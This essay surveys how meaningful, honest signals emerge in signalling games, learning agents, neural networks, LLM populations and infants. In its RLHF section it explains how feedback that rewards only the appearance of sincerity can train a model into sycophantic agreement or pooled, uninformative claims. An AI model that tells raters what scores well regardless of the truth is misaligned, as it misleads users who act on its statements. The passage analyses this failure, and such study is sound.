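# How honest signals with shared meaning could emerge in trained agents, and when feedback rewards only the appearance of sincerity

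## What makes a signal meaningful, honest or sincere

Signalling is the transfer of information from a party that has it to one that acts on it. Biologists study it in alarm calls and threat displays, economists in warranties and diplomas, and philosophers in ordinary speech. All of them ask how a sound or gesture with no inherent meaning comes to carry information, and why senders do not just send whatever suits them. Both questions also arise for artificial agents, which developers train by rewarding some outputs more than others. This training can produce signals that people or other agents can safely act on, but it can also produce an agent that has only learned to sound reliable.

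In a simple example of signaling, a buyer wants a waterproof jacket from a shop where three in ten jackets are waterproof. Both kinds look alike and cost the same, so she can't tell them apart, but the shop assistant can. He tells her "It's waterproof" or "It isn't", and she buys the jacket or leaves without it. The assistant is the *sender*, the buyer is the *receiver*, the fact about the jacket is the *state*, and his answer is the *message*. Giving either answer takes him no effort, and she cannot check it on the spot (economists call this cheap talk). She scores one point if she buys a waterproof jacket or leaves an ordinary one, and no points otherwise. The assistant's payoff is separate, and his interests may or may not match hers.

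### From cue to signal

Suppose a shop assistant checks the stock list whenever he is unsure, and regular customers notice that his answers are usually right after he checks it. His checking is a *cue* because it informs customers, but he doesn't do it for its effect on them. A *signal*, by contrast, is a behaviour that evolution or learning has shaped through its effect on a receiver, who has adapted to respond to it.

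Smit (2016), in *The Transition from Animal to Linguistic Communication*, gives the biologists' definition of a signal as an act or structure that affects the behaviour of other organisms, evolved because of those effects, and works because the response also evolved. A predator's height is only a cue, because prey may flee from a tall animal but predators did not evolve to be tall because of that effect. Biologists class a push as coercion, because it moves its target whether or not the target has an evolved response.

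Smit's example of a cue that became a signal is a dog baring its teeth. A dog about to bite bares its teeth, and an opponent that noticed this benefited because it could flee or threaten back before the attack. Selection then acted on both animals, and according to the standard hypothesis, teeth-baring became a separate threat display, which dogs now use in contests.

Learning can have the same effect as selection, and much faster. *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* (Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao, 2017) treats evolution, learning and deliberate choice as processes in which the consequences of a behaviour change the rules that produce it. The assistant might discover that customers trust him more after he has looked at the list, and start glancing at it before every answer, whether he reads it or not. The glance is then a signal in the technical sense, but customers can no longer infer from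 it that he has read the list. Once a sender can produce a cue at will, the cue stays linked to the facts only if something maintains that link. The glance is a small example of *apparent sincerity*, which consists of features that make a receiver judge a message sincere, whether or not it is.

### Information, convention and intention

People use the word "meaning" for at least three different things, and a signal can have one of them without the others.

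The weakest is information. For Shea and colleagues, a signal carries information about the state when it changes the probabilities of the possible states, and its informational content is the list of probabilities after the signal arrives. Before the assistant speaks, the list for a jacket is 0.3 for waterproof and 0.7 for ordinary. If he always tells the truth, "It's waterproof" changes it to 1 and 0. Suppose instead he says "It's waterproof" of every waterproof jacket and half the ordinary ones. Out of a hundred jackets, he says it of 30 that are waterproof and 35 that aren't, so the probability that a jacket is waterproof when he says so is 30/65, or about 46%. His statement still carries information, because it raises the probability from 30%, but it doesn't change what the buyer does. With a 46% chance of getting what she wants, she does better to leave, and she would also leave on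 hearing "It isn't". Information in this sense doesn't require anyone to use it well either, because, as Shea and colleagues note, the signals would have exactly the same informational content if the receiver reliably picked the worst act in every state.

A richer kind of meaning comes from convention. *Minimal Requirements for the Emergence of Learned Signaling* holds that a population needs a consensus on how to produce and interpret signals for communication to work. The philosopher David Lewis modelled this in the 1960s as a game between a sender who sees the state of the world and a receiver who sees only the message. Lewis assumed that the players are rational and know a great deal about what the other knows. Brian Skyrms later replaced that assumption with evolution or simple learning, which makes the model usable for animals and software.

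The model uses the idea of an *equilibrium*, a pair of habits, one for the sender and one for the receiver, in which neither side would do better by changing its habit while the other keeps its own. The equilibrium is strict if any such change would leave the side that makes it worse off. *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers* (Skyrms, 2008) describes two kinds of equilibrium that matter here, in a version of the game where both players always receive the same payoff. To match that version, suppose for now that the assistant also gets a point whenever the buyer's act fits the jacket.

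- In a *signalling system* each state has its own signal and each signal gets the right response. The assistant says "It's waterproof" of waterproof jackets only, the buyer believes him, and both score a point every time. The equilibrium is strict. It would work just as well with the two phrases swapped, or with a cough and a whistle, and this is the sense in which the meaning is conventional.
- In a *pooling* equilibrium the sender ignores the state and the receiver ignores the signal. The assistant says "It's waterproof" of everything. The buyer pays no attention and leaves, which is right seven times in ten, so both average 0.7. If she alone began to believe him she would buy every jacket and average 0.3. If he alone began to tell the truth she wouldn't be listening. Both would gain by moving to the signalling system together, and neither gains by moving first.

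With three or more states there can also be partial pooling, where some states share a signal but not all of them do. If an assistant uses "waterproof" both for jackets that keep out a storm and for jackets that keep out only a drizzle, and another word for the rest, the buyer learns that a "waterproof" jacket will keep out a drizzle but not whether it will keep out a storm.

Shea and colleagues build a second notion, functional content, on this base. A signal has functional content only if some process of selection holds the system at an equilibrium and the receiver responds to that signal differently than to some other. Its content is the state whose match with the response helps to sustain both the sending and the responding. Their example is the snake call of vervet monkeys, small African primates with different alarm calls for different predators. Running for cover has helped the monkeys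 when there was a snake, so the content of the call is "snake", even if most calls are false alarms. Judged only by probabilities, such a call would indicate a snake rather weakly. On the functional account a particular call can be false, and lying is possible only if messages can be false.

The third kind of meaning belongs to speakers. In *Meaning*, Grice (1957) distinguished natural from nonnatural meaning. Spots that mean measles have natural meaning, because they can mean measles only if the patient has it. Three rings on the bell of a bus have nonnatural meaning, because they mean that the bus is full even if the conductor is mistaken and it isn't. Grice asked what someone has to do to mean something nonnaturally.

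Grice proposed, roughly, that to mean something is to intend to produce a belief (or some other response) in an audience by way of the audience's recognition of that intention. Intending to cause a belief is not enough. A murderer who leaves another man's handkerchief at the scene wants the detective to draw a conclusion, but he hasn't told the detective anything. It also isn't enough for the audience to recognize the intention, because the response has to depend on that recognition. Grice compared showing a man a photograph of his wife with another man and drawing him a picture of the same scene. The husband would learn the same thing from the photograph if he came upon it by accident, but the drawing works only if he takes it as an attempt to inform him, since otherwise it might be a doodle.

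Scott-Phillips makes the same point in *Meaning in animal and human communication* with an example from a bar. Someone who leaves an empty glass where a friend can see it gives evidence of wanting a drink, while someone who catches the friend's eye and tilts the glass is asking for one. The overt element in the second case is the *communicative intention*, which is the sender's intention that the receiver recognise an attempt to convey something. Scott-Phillips adds that this kind of meaning and the functional kind explain different things. Grice describes a psychological mechanism by which communication can work, whereas the function of an alarm call explains why the call exists. A biologist can therefore be right that a call functions to warn of eagles without having shown that the monkeys intend to communicate anything.

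Researchers disagree about whether the third kind applies to machines. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, describe three claims that can't all be true: chatbot text is meaningful, text is meaningful only if its producer has communicative intentions, and chatbots have none. They reject the second. In one of their examples, a doctor reads the time off a stopped watch and tells a nurse to give a patient her medicine in two hours. The instruction has a public meaning that the nurse can follow, even though it specifies a different time from the one the doctor intended. Emily Bender and colleagues, whom Stone and Stojnić cite as opponents, hold that the meaning readers find in chatbot text is an illusion on the readers' part. Much about honesty can be studied without settling this dispute. For example, an observer can count cases to test whether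 a chatbot's use of "It's waterproof" depends on the jacket in the way customers assume.

### True, honest, sincere

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), the most widely accepted definition of lying is roughly that a person lies by making a statement she believes to be false, intending someone else to believe it. A lie can therefore happen to be true, because *sincerity* depends on whether the speaker believes the statement, and *truth* on whether it matches the world. For the same reason, a sincere statement can be false.

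If the stock list contains an error and the assistant reads it out, his statement is false but sincere. The reverse happens in Jean-Paul Sartre's story "The Wall", where a prisoner, Pablo Ibbieta, wants to mislead his interrogators about a comrade named Gris. He tells them that Gris is in the cemetery, though he believes Gris is at his cousins' house. Gris happens to be in the cemetery, so Ibbieta's statement is true, but it is still a lie on the traditional definition.

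A statement can also be true and sincere but still meant to mislead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman whose boyfriend asks whether she has seen her former boyfriend, Valentino, this week. She answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for two weeks. This is true, but she went on a date with him the night before. An assistant who says of an ordinary jacket "That's from the same factory as our waterproof range" misleads in the same way. Some philosophers count such remarks as lies. The traditional definition of lying excludes them because the speaker believes what they say.

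An *honest signal* is one whose use varies with the state in the way the receiver takes it to. Honesty in this sense is a property of a pattern of use over many occasions. One wrong line in the stock list hardly affects the pattern, but if the whole list is wrong, an assistant who sincerely relies on it sends a useless signal. If the assistant makes the factory remark as readily about ordinary jackets as about waterproof ones, the remark is true each time but dishonest as a signal, because buyers take it as a sign of waterproofing, which it doesn't track. A coloured tag printed from a correct database is an honest signal even though nobody is being sincere.

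Judging whether a language model is sincere requires a stand-in for belief. Researchers can estimate what the model represents as true, for example from the probabilities it assigns to possible answers, and compare that estimate with what the model claims. The comparison is only as reliable as the estimate. It can also show that the model's claims have no consistent relation to the estimate, which is neither sincerity nor lying. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called such indifference to truth in people "bullshit".

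### What training rewards

Suppose a language model now answers customers on the shop's website. Its *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each possible output in every situation. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an output and receives a number, the reward. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters to make outputs with above-average rewards more probable and those with below-average rewards less probable. If answers to a question average 0.6, for example, one that scores 0.9 becomes more probable. Over many thousands of rounds, the policy comes to favour outputs that score well. Because the reward doesn't include the reason for the score, training reinforces an answer that scored well for being correct just as much as one that scored equally well for its confident tone.

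Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, derives those numbers from people's judgements. Developers start with a model that has already learned to produce text and have it write several answers to the same prompt. Human raters then mark which answers they prefer. Raters can't read every answer in a long training run, so the developers use these comparisons to train a second model, the *reward model*, to score any answer. It is usually trained so that if one answer outscores another by d points, the predicted probability that a rater prefers it is 1/(1 + e^(−d)). Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means about 73%. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write answers that score highly, usually with a penalty for straying too far from the original model.

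The rater is in roughly the same position as the buyer, reading a message about something she may be unable to check. Stone and Stojnić stress that a reward model scores texts and isn't guaranteed to favour one proposition over another. It might just favour certain words. They imagine a user who asks which of two claims is right and adds that he thinks it's the first. A model that tends to agree answers "Yes, it's the first" when the first is right and "Yes, it's the second" when the second is right.

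A reward can favour honesty only if it depends on the state of the world as well as on how the message strikes the receiver. Write the reward as r(state, message). If r gives each message the same score whatever the state, then the message that scores best for a waterproof jacket also scores best for an ordinary one. Training then pushes the model towards sending that message in both cases, which is called pooling. The model may keep telling the truth for a while out of habits it learned from its original training text, but the reward does nothing to maintain those habits. If r does vary with the state, different jackets can have different best messages, and honest reports can score highest. This isn't guaranteed, because a shop that gives a bonus for getting rid of leaky stock has also tied reward to the state, but in a way that can reward hiding the leak. Most real feedback depends only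 partly on the state, because raters can check some claims and not others. A rater who catches a mistake in arithmetic may have no idea whether a jacket she has never touched keeps out the rain.

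## How arbitrary signals acquire meaning when both sides want the same thing

People who share a language can use it to agree on a code, but it is less obvious how a sender and a receiver with no common language could settle on what a signal means. The game Lewis published in 1969 isolates this problem by giving both players the same payoff, so the sender never gains by misleading the receiver and the only difficulty is coordination.

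### Lewis's game

The game has a set of states, a set of signals, a set of acts, and a probability P(s) for each state s. Freeborn (2025), in *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games*, writes the sender's strategy as σ(m | s), the probability of sending signal m in state s, and the receiver's strategy as ρ(a | m), the probability of choosing act a after signal m. In the standard version there are equally many states, signals and acts, and each state has exactly one right act. Both players get 1 if the receiver chooses the right act and 0 otherwise. Their expected payoff is therefore the probability of success:

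Σₛ P(s) Σₘ σ(m | s) ρ(aₛ | m), where aₛ is the right act in state s.

The payoff depends on the state and the act but not on the signal, so nothing in the game favours one code over another. With n signals there are n! signalling systems, or two for two signals, six for three and 40,320 for eight. Each earns the maximum payoff of 1, but the players have to end up in the same one.

### Learning with urns

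Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues, in *Learning to signal*, study the smallest version of the game with a very simple learning rule. To put it in terms of the shop, suppose that half the jackets are now waterproof, that the assistant can only cough or whistle, and that the buyer comes back every day. He has one urn for waterproof jackets and one for ordinary jackets, and each contains a "cough" ball and a "whistle" ball. She has one urn for coughs and one for whistles, and each contains a "buy" ball and a "leave" ball. A round goes like this:

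1. Chance picks a waterproof or an ordinary jacket, and the assistant sees which it is.
2. He draws a ball at random from the urn for that kind of jacket and makes the sound marked on it.
3. She draws a ball at random from the urn for that sound and buys or leaves.
4. If her act fits the jacket, each of them returns the ball and adds another of the same kind. If it doesn't, they return the balls and change nothing.

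At first every draw is even, so they succeed half the time. Suppose the first round goes well: the jacket is waterproof, he coughs and she buys. His waterproof urn now has two cough balls and one whistle ball, and her cough urn has two buy balls and one leave ball. The next time a jacket is waterproof, they can succeed in two ways:

- He coughs and she buys: 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9.
- He whistles and she buys: 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6.

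The sum is 8/18 + 3/18 = 11/18, or about 61%.

Success with an ordinary jacket is now less likely, because a cough makes her more likely to buy. The chance is 1/2 × 1/3 for a cough plus 1/2 × 1/2 for a whistle, or 5/12 (about 42%). Averaged over both kinds of jacket, the chance of success has risen only from 50% to 51.4%. But three fifths of the successes with ordinary jackets now follow a whistle. If the next success is one of those, the chance of success becomes 5/9 for each kind of jacket, which raises the average to about 56%. If she instead succeeds by leaving after a cough, the two lessons cancel out and the chance returns to 1/2 for each kind.

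Argiento and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, the players' share of successful rounds approaches 1 in the long run. Their proof tracks a quantity Q, the share of the assistant's balls that are waterproof-cough times the share that are ordinary-whistle, minus the share that are waterproof-whistle times the share that are ordinary-cough. Q is zero when the assistant is equally likely to cough for either kind of jacket, so a cough carries no information. If Q isn't zero, further play on average pushes it further from zero until the code is perfect. The randomness of the draws prevents the process from settling where Q is zero. The two possible codes are equally likely to emerge, but if the urns start with different numbers of balls than in this setup, one code may be more likely than the other, though the players still reach a perfect code.

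For this to happen, each player only has to remember which choices were rewarded and be more inclined to repeat them. Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2018) point out in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game* that the players may not even be aware that they are in a communication game.

### How learners get stuck

In 1996 Skyrms claimed that "the emergence of meaning is a moral certainty", by which he meant that its probability is too close to 1 for anyone to perceive the difference. He quotes the line in *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games*, where he asks how far the early results generalise. Those results depend quite heavily on there being two equally likely states.

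In the original shop, where most jackets are ordinary, a buyer who always leaves is right 70% of the time. Barrett and Zollman (2008), in *The Role of Forgetting in the Evolution and Learning of Language*, explain why this is a problem for urn learners. Successes with ordinary jackets can fill both of the buyer's urns with "leave" balls, and the rule never removes them because it has no penalty for failure.

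Evolutionary models show the same difficulty. *Some dynamics of signaling games* (Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues, 2014) discusses the replicator dynamics, a standard model in which a strategy's share of a population grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average. When a population of senders meets a population of receivers and the two states are equally likely, almost every starting mix evolves to a signalling system. When one state is likelier, a whole region of starting mixes leads to receivers always choosing the act for that state. With mutation added, almost all starting mixes lead to signalling again if receivers mutate often enough relative to senders (equal rates are enough).

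With three or more states, learners can get stuck even when all states are equally likely. Barrett and Zollman ran urn learning 1,000 times for each number of states, with a million plays per run, and counted a run as a failure if its success rate was below 80% at the end. With three states, 9.6% of runs failed, compared with 21.9% with four and 59.4% with eight. The cut-off is lenient for eight states, because a run that confuses only two of them can succeed seven times in eight and still pass.

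These runs fail by partial pooling, as when the assistant used one word for both storm jackets and drizzle jackets. In an adaptation of Barrett and Zollman's worked example, the buyer can take a jacket for the mountains, take it for town, or leave it. The assistant coughs for both useful kinds and either whistles or hums for the useless kind. The buyer guesses between mountains and town when she hears a cough, and leaves the jacket when she hears anything else. They succeed half the time with each useful kind and always with the useless kind, so their average success rate across the three kinds is 2/3.

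Reserving the whistle for drizzle jackets would be better. But if the assistant makes that change alone, the buyer still leaves whenever he whistles. They then succeed half the time with storm jackets, never with drizzle jackets and always with useless ones, so their average success rate drops to 1/2. He also has no unused sound that he could introduce without confusing her, which Huttegger and colleagues list as a defining feature of partial pooling.

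Hu and colleagues prove that the expected payoff of urn learners rises on average and settles down, but that it can settle at an imperfect code, so more practice doesn't necessarily help. The codes they settle on can contain synonyms (several signals for one state) and bottlenecks (one signal for several states), as long as no link between a state and a signal belongs to both. Urn learners have a positive probability of reaching any code of this kind. Such a code divides the states and signals into separate groups, each built around one state or one signal, and its success rate is the number of groups divided by the number of states. The jacket example has two groups and three states, so its success rate is 2/3. Barrett and Zollman's failed runs approached success rates of about 2/3 with three states and about 3/4 with four.

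A perfect code is the best outcome for two players with a common interest, but their chance of getting stuck short of it depends a lot on the learning rule. When Barrett and Zollman added two balls after a success and removed one after a failure, the share of eight-state runs in the highest band of success rates rose from 40.6% to 88.8%. They also tested rules under which old successes gradually lose weight. Forgetting helps because a half-successful habit otherwise keeps being rewarded, and after thousands of rounds there are too many balls in the urns for a better habit to catch up.

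### The bootstrapping objection

All these learners find out after every round whether they succeeded, and in some models they find out much more. *Minimal Requirements for the Emergence of Learned Signaling* describes Luc Steels's naming game, in which a speaker tries to direct a hearer to one of several objects that both can see. If the hearer picks the wrong object, the speaker indicates the right one, and both may then adjust their associations between words and objects.

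Blythe and Fisch (2025), in *Exploiting individual differences to bootstrap communication*, object that this assumes what it should explain. An agent that can show which object it meant can already communicate that meaning, so the new word is redundant. They call this the signal redundancy paradox.

A defender of Lewis's game can reply that its players don't need to point at anything, because they can learn that a signal failed from what happens next, as when the buyer goes out in the rain and gets wet, or a monkey runs the wrong way and an eagle catches it. Blythe and Fisch answer that predation communicates failure at least as forcefully as pointing does, so the paradox applies there too. This seems weaker than their original objection, because an eagle can catch a monkey whether or not the monkeys share a convention. The paradox is more serious for the many human words whose misunderstanding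 has no such immediate consequence.

Their own model removes feedback completely. Each agent stores remembered signals for every possible meaning. In each interaction, the signaller picks a topic and draws a signal from its memories for that topic. The receiver then draws an interpretation at random, weighting each meaning by how likely that topic seemed beforehand and by how often it would itself use this signal for it. The receiver never learns whether its interpretation was correct, but it assumes so and stores the signal under that meaning, while its older memories fade a little.

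Instead of relying on feedback, the agents tend to use signals as they have seen others use them, and their expectations about the topic partly agree before anyone signals. Blythe and Fisch attribute this agreement to shared intentionality, the human capacity to align mental states with others, which infants use when they attend to the same thing as an adult. The agents must also differ in how they use signals, and their random encounters are enough to produce these differences.

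Three quantities measure these conditions. C is how much the situation narrows down the topic, A is how well the expectations of signaller and receiver agree, and V is how much agents differ in their use of signals. C and V run from 0 to 1, and A has a maximum of 1. For a large, well-connected society in which all meanings are equally common and the situation narrows down the topic only slightly, Blythe and Fisch derive that communication emerges from random signalling if

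λα < C(1 − V)(A − (1 − V)/(1 + V)).

Here λ is the rate at which memories fade, and α is the strength of a built-in tendency to use any signal for any meaning. If all agents are identical, V is 0 and the last bracket becomes A − 1, which can't be positive, so communication never starts. In one of their simulations, λ is 0.01, α is 0.05, C is 0.05 and A is 1, so the formula gives a minimum V of about 0.005. If A were 0.5 instead, V would have to exceed about a third.

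Surprisingly, differences between agents help them agree. In this model, each agent's usage moves towards the society's average, and the agents who least often use the most popular signal for a meaning move the most. The popular signal gains more use among these agents than it loses among the others, so a small accidental lead grows into a convention.

Blythe and Fisch also find that feedback works only when the number of meanings is below 1/(λα), which is 2,000 for the values above. With more meanings, lucky successes are too rare at the start to build on. Without feedback there is no such limit. Their formulas agreed well with simulations, but they did not test them against people. The model also assumes the agreement in expectations, so it moves part of the explanation from language to social cognition.

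### Understanding a message by its parts

People build messages out of parts rather than learning a separate, unrelated signal for each meaning. Someone who knows what "red" means learns something from "red kaftan" without knowing what a kaftan is. Freeborn asks whether receivers in signalling games can do this too.

In his main example, a professor is equally likely to wear a red dress, a blue dress, a red suit or a blue suit. One sender reports the type of clothing, another reports the colour, and the receiver has to name the outfit. Urn learners can reach a perfect code in this game. Each message then halves the number of possible outfits, so it carries log₂(0.5/0.25) = 1 bit of information about the outfit, and the pair carries 2 bits.

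The receiver, however, has a separate urn for each pair of messages, so it treats "dress" plus "red" and "dress" plus "blue" as unrelated signals. If the colour message goes missing, the receiver can't use "dress" by itself, even though the sender has only ever used it for dresses. Michael Franke and Travis LaCroix had already argued, for reasons like this, that receivers in these games don't treat the parts of a message as meaningful, and Freeborn agrees about the standard models.

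Freeborn then builds two receivers that do better. The minimalist receiver learns only from the individual messages, so a success with "dress" and "red" strengthens its response to each word separately. The generalist receiver learns from all the information available, in effect estimating how every combination of messages and acts goes together. Both can still use one message when they have lost the other. The rest of the game stays largely the same, which suggests that the earlier failure came from how the receiver stored its experience, not from what the players were rewarded for. Human learners don't seem to have this problem. Freeborn cites laboratory experiments in which people quickly worked out what the parts of an artificial signal meant and applied them to combinations they hadn't seen.

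An observer who looked only at the senders' messages and the success rate would have concluded that the standard receiver understood the word "dress". This kind of mistake is much easier to make with neural networks.

### Messages that vary and messages that matter

*Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020) surveys experiments in which neural networks play games derived from Lewis's. In one experiment, the sender network receives two photographs, for example a dog and a car, with one marked as the target, and sends a single symbol to the receiver network. The receiver gets the same photographs in random order and picks one, and both networks are rewarded if it picks the target. The photographs came from about 500 categories, and the networks learned to play well from this reward alone.

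Diane Bouchacourt and Marco Baroni tested whether the symbols had come to mean things like "dog" and "car" by showing patches of random noise to networks trained on photographs. The networks communicated about the noise nearly as well as about the photographs, so their symbols probably conveyed comparisons of superficial visual properties, such as which image was brighter in some area. Lazaridou and Baroni note that such a strategy might need only two symbols. The reward depended on the state, since the receiver had to find the actual target, but the relevant state was which of the two images was the target, not what the images showed.

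In more complicated tasks it can be unclear whether agents are communicating at all. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, distinguish two requirements:

- *Positive signalling*: an agent's messages depend statistically on what it observes or on what it does.
- *Positive listening*: at least one message changes how another agent behaves, compared with receiving no message.

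Agents can learn to send informative messages even when nobody responds to them, although such messages are pointless. Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of neural agents on simple games with randomly drawn payoffs, in which each agent could send the other a message without penalty before acting. In some cases, an agent's messages carried information about its next action but had no effect on the other agent. They explain this as a by-product of the task and of how the networks are built. Such messages are only cues, because no receiver's response has shaped them.

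They also found that most existing measures detect only positive signalling. Speaker consistency, for example, is the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action:

Σ p(a, m) log [p(a, m) / (p(a) p(m))], summed over actions a and messages m.

If the sender has two equally likely actions, the mutual information between its message and its action is 1 bit when the message always reveals the action and 0 when the two are unrelated. It does not measure whether any other agent uses the message.

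Even with the other agent's action in it, the same formula can fail to detect communication. Suppose one agent always announces its action truthfully and the other always chooses the best response. The payoffs change from game to game, so the best response to a given message changes too. Averaged over many games, message and response look unrelated and the measure is about zero, although the second agent relies on the message every time.

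To avoid this, Lowe and colleagues propose a measure called the causal influence of communication. For each game, the experimenter substitutes every possible message while holding everything else fixed, and computes how much the receiver's action probabilities change. If the receiver ignores the messages, the result is zero.

Removing the channel to see whether the agents do worse isn't conclusive either, according to Lazaridou and Baroni, because the channel adds network capacity that may have helped the agents learn the task even if they never used the channel to communicate.

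### Conventions among language models

Unlike the cougher and the buyer, language models start with a language, but they can still face a choice between equally good names. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024, published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli tested whether a population of language models would settle on one name.

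Each population had 24 copies of the same model. At each step the experimenters paired two copies at random, and each chose one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Every prompt listed the results of that copy's last five interactions but didn't mention that there was a population. The experimenters shuffled the list of letters each time so that its order couldn't bias the choice. They used three of Meta's Llama models and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and ran the main experiment up to 40 times per model.

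The populations converged on a single letter. This took about 15 rounds for three of the four models and longer for the oldest, Llama 2. Populations of 200 also converged, as did populations choosing from 26 letters.

Some letters won more often than others, even when individual copies showed no preference on their first move. Flint Ashery and colleagues traced how this happened in a simpler game with only the letters Q and M. With an empty memory, Llama 3.1 chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which isn't significantly different from half. By the third interaction it chose M 56.3% of the time, because it responded differently to mirror-image histories. After failing with M and then with Q, it chose M 84.8% of the time, but after failing with Q and then with M, it chose Q only 45.1% of the time. Later pairings amplified the difference until M took over.

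Flint Ashery and colleagues then let populations settle on one letter and added copies that always used the other. Earlier experiments with people had suggested that a committed minority of about 25% can overturn a convention. Among the language models, the required share ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and which letter was established. Llama 3.1 populations sometimes abandoned the weaker letter without any committed copies.

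Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg criticised the experiment, arguing that agreement is trivial if agents repeat whatever worked last, and that the models may recognise a coordination game from their training data and reproduce its known outcome. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli answer that if each pair kept repeating its first success, this would hinder agreement across the population, because different pairs succeed with different letters. When they asked several models whether they were facing one player or a population, every response was one player. Knowing the game also doesn't tell a model which letter to choose, and a model following a memorised script towards agreement shouldn't give up an established letter because of a few dissenters.

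The critics do seem to be right about where the individual habits come from. In the two-letter game, Llama 3.1 repeated a successful letter 99.4% of the time and switched after a failure 97.3% of the time, starting with its second move. Unlike the urn learners, which had to build their habits from nothing, it can't have learned these habits within the game, so they must have come from earlier training or the prompt. But these habits don't determine which letter wins, and the collective bias and the tipping points are hard to explain as recall.

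The experiment is also narrower than Lewis's game because it has no states. In Steels's naming game, a word picks out one object among several, whereas these agents scored points whenever their letters matched, regardless of which letter they used or what else was true. A letter in this experiment is fully a convention, but the agents have no fact to report with it, so they can't use it honestly or dishonestly.

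## How infants come to communicate on purpose

The urn learners reach a code without intending to inform anyone. Similarly, a newborn's cry brings a parent long before the infant cries in order to bring one. Around their first birthday most infants start pointing at things for other people, and within another two or three years they begin to lie. Psychologists broadly agree on this order, but they disagree about what a one-year-old is trying to do when she points. She may want to change what an adult knows or feels, or she may just have learned that pointing gets a reaction she likes.

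### From crying to words

Bates, Camaioni and Volterra (1975), in *The acquisition of performatives prior to speech*, divided early communication into three stages. They took the names from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who distinguished the effect of an utterance on the listener (perlocutionary), what the speaker intends to do by it (illocutionary) and the act of putting it into words (locutionary). Dimitrova (2020), in *The Role of Common Ground on Object Use*, gives ages and examples for each stage:

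- In the *perlocutionary* stage, up to about 10 months, infants' behaviour affects adults whether or not they mean it to. A six-month-old makes a strident noise and a parent answers, "You are not happy, are you?", although nobody can tell whether the infant meant to complain.
- In the *illocutionary* stage, from about 10 months, infants use looks and gestures deliberately. An infant who wants a toy stares at her parent's face while stretching out an arm towards it.
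- In the *locutionary* stage, from about 12 months, they begin to do the same things with words that refer to something, such as saying "juice" instead of reaching for the cup.

Evolution may have shaped crying for its effect on parents. If so, a cry is a signal in the biologists' sense even when the infant doesn't intend to communicate.

Parents help infants into the second stage by treating early noises and looks as if they were messages, which lets infants discover the effects of their own behaviour. Infants are quick to notice such connections. Casillas and Hilbrink's *Communicative act development* describes an experiment in which a string joined an infant's leg to a mobile above the crib. Infants of two to three months soon learned that kicking moved the mobile. Later in infancy, they can pull a cloth to get a toy lying on it, which shows that they can separate a means from an end.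 Bates and colleagues thought that infants start to communicate on purpose when they apply this kind of reasoning to people.

Bates and colleagues described two ways of doing so. In a *protoimperative*, the infant uses an adult to get an object, as with the toy. In a *protodeclarative*, she uses an object to get an adult's attention, for example by pointing at a clown on a unicycle so that her father looks too. Protodeclaratives develop gradually. Infants first "show off" by repeating whatever attracted attention before, then hold objects up to show them, then hand them over, and finally point.

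The original study followed only three children, between the ages of 2 and 16 months, so it couldn't establish how regular the sequence is. Later researchers haven't agreed on which function comes first. *Growing Communicators* (Karadağ, Westermann and Bazhydai, 2026) reviews laboratory studies on the question. One research group found imperative pointing at 11 months, before declarative pointing, and another found both at 9 months.

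### What means and ends leave out

In Bates's model, an infant gestures at her father because she treats him as a tool for getting toys. Dimitrova (2013), in *It Takes More Than Mean-End Differentiation to Intentionally Communicate in Infancy*, objects that this doesn't explain how he knows what she wants. If someone holds out a bottle, the person who takes it can't tell from the gesture alone whether to open it, fill it or put it away. Similarly, drawing attention to a pair of glasses on a table doesn't convey why they matter. Dimitrova accepts that infants need means-end reasoning, but argues that communication also requires knowledge that both sides share about the object.

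This objection is stronger as a claim about successful communication than as a claim about infants, because at first the parent could be doing all the interpreting. Dimitrova's later paper describes something close to this. At about seven months, infants bang, throw and mouth objects regardless of what the objects are for. By about 14 months, they are learning the usual uses of everyday objects, and parents begin to see clear purposes in the infants' gestures about those objects. The change could come from what the infant intends, what the parent can guess, or both.

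Bates also came to think that intentional communication requires more than using means to reach ends. In *The emergence of intentional communication*, Bretherton and Bates (1979) wrote that it becomes possible when an infant develops a "theory of mind", the ability to attribute mental states to others. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how much of this ability infants have when they begin to point.

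### What pointing requires

Tomasello, Carpenter and Liszkowski (2007), in *A New Look at Infant Pointing*, give the most detailed argument that they have quite a lot of it. The paper starts with how pointing works between adults. Suppose two friends are walking and talking about the weather when one points at a bicycle leaning against a tree. The other can see the bicycle, but she doesn't know whether he means the whole bicycle, its colour or its unusual seat. She also doesn't know why he is pointing. He might think she would like to buy it, or he might be warning her that her ex-boyfriend is nearby.

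She can only work this out from their *common ground*, the things they both know and both know they both know. It isn't enough for each of them to know something separately. Suppose she has been thinking about buying special tyres but has told nobody, and she sees that the bicycle has exactly those tyres. She won't think he is pointing at them, because as far as she knows, he has no idea that she wants them.

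Tomasello and colleagues distinguish three intentions in a point like this:

- The *referential intention* is that the receiver attend to something, in this case the bicycle.
- The *social intention* is what the sender wants the receiver to do, know or feel as a result.
- The *communicative intention* is that both of them know together that the sender wants this.

The last of these comes from Grice, and it matters because it prompts the receiver to look for a reason. If a woman on a park bench points insistently at a tree, her companion has to ask why she wants him to see it.

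Tomasello and colleagues group infants' social intentions under three motives: wanting someone to do something (requesting), to know something useful (informing) or to feel the same way about something (sharing). Bates's protodeclarative covers both informing and sharing. The same gesture can serve different motives depending on common ground. A man who points out a set of keys to a woman is informing her where they are if both know that she has lost them, but he is probably asking her to fetch them if both know that he has lost them.

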